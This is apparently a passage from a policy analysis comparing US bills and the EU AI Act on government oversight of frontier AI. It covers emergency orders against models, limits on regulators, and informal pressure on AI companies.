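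Other proposals deal more with the government's own AI. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, called for accountability when agencies adopt AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. FRONTIER grew out of that draft but contains only the part on frontier oversight, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Schiff introduced a separate bill in June, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which would set limits and oversight for military weapons and surveillance systems that use AI, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. Schiff's bill would probably help more than MONITOR against a president who wanted to misuse the army's AI.

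The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds governments in many of their civilian uses of AI. It bans systems that score people on their social behaviour when the score leads to unfair treatment. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child. Even then, they normally need a judge or an independent authority to approve it first. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

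The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. EU countries insisted on keeping control of national security, which the EU's treaties leave to each member state. An intelligence service may therefore be able to track a crowd in ways that the police cannot. A government that wanted to watch its opponents could give the job to that service and describe the opponents as a security threat.

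The exemption has some limits. If police use the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the act applies to that use. Courts can also review whether a government is entitled to rely on national security. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected several governments' argument that national security put their rules on retaining phone data outside EU privacy law. The European Commission, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, doesn't answer to any one national leader, so a prime minister who wanted to delay a critic's model could not simply dismiss the regulator.

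### Speed and informal pressure

One of the main objections to Anthropic's draft is that strong limits on the regulator could make it too slow to stop a dangerous model. A model could help someone attack a hospital's computers on the day of its release, while government lawyers were still preparing their petition. The draft tells the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, points out in Hashim's article that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

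However, much of the delay could come from a shortage of staff, which weakening the courts' role would not fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says OpenAI's proposed requirement to test models before release would be effective only if CAISI had enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

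A regulator can also act first and justify itself soon afterwards. FRONTIER's provisional orders work this way, and the commerce secretary can skip advance notice when the danger is too close to allow it. But 45 days is a long time for an order based on a preliminary finding. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. If the secretary's first order had the same limit, and only a court could extend it, officials could still stop a dangerous model within hours, and the president in the example would have to defend the delay in court by mid-March.

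Even if Congress rejected all the bills, the government could still pressure AI companies. Officials limited the release of two companies' models in June 2026, when none of the bills had become law. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who has proposed a law on shutting down rogue models, says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. When a demand is informal, a company has little to challenge in court.

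Without a law, officials also have to rely on what companies volunteer. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote that voluntary transparency commitments go only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

A new law would leave existing forms of pressure in place unless Congress also restricted them. FRONTIER's July version partly does this by making its emergency orders the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the letter that took Fable 5 offline, because Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the model. A future secretary could give the same reason and avoid the bill's hearing, time limit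 and report to Congress. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover every order that restricts a model because of what it can do, whichever law officials cite. Even then, it would not cover an informal request to a company that wants government contracts.
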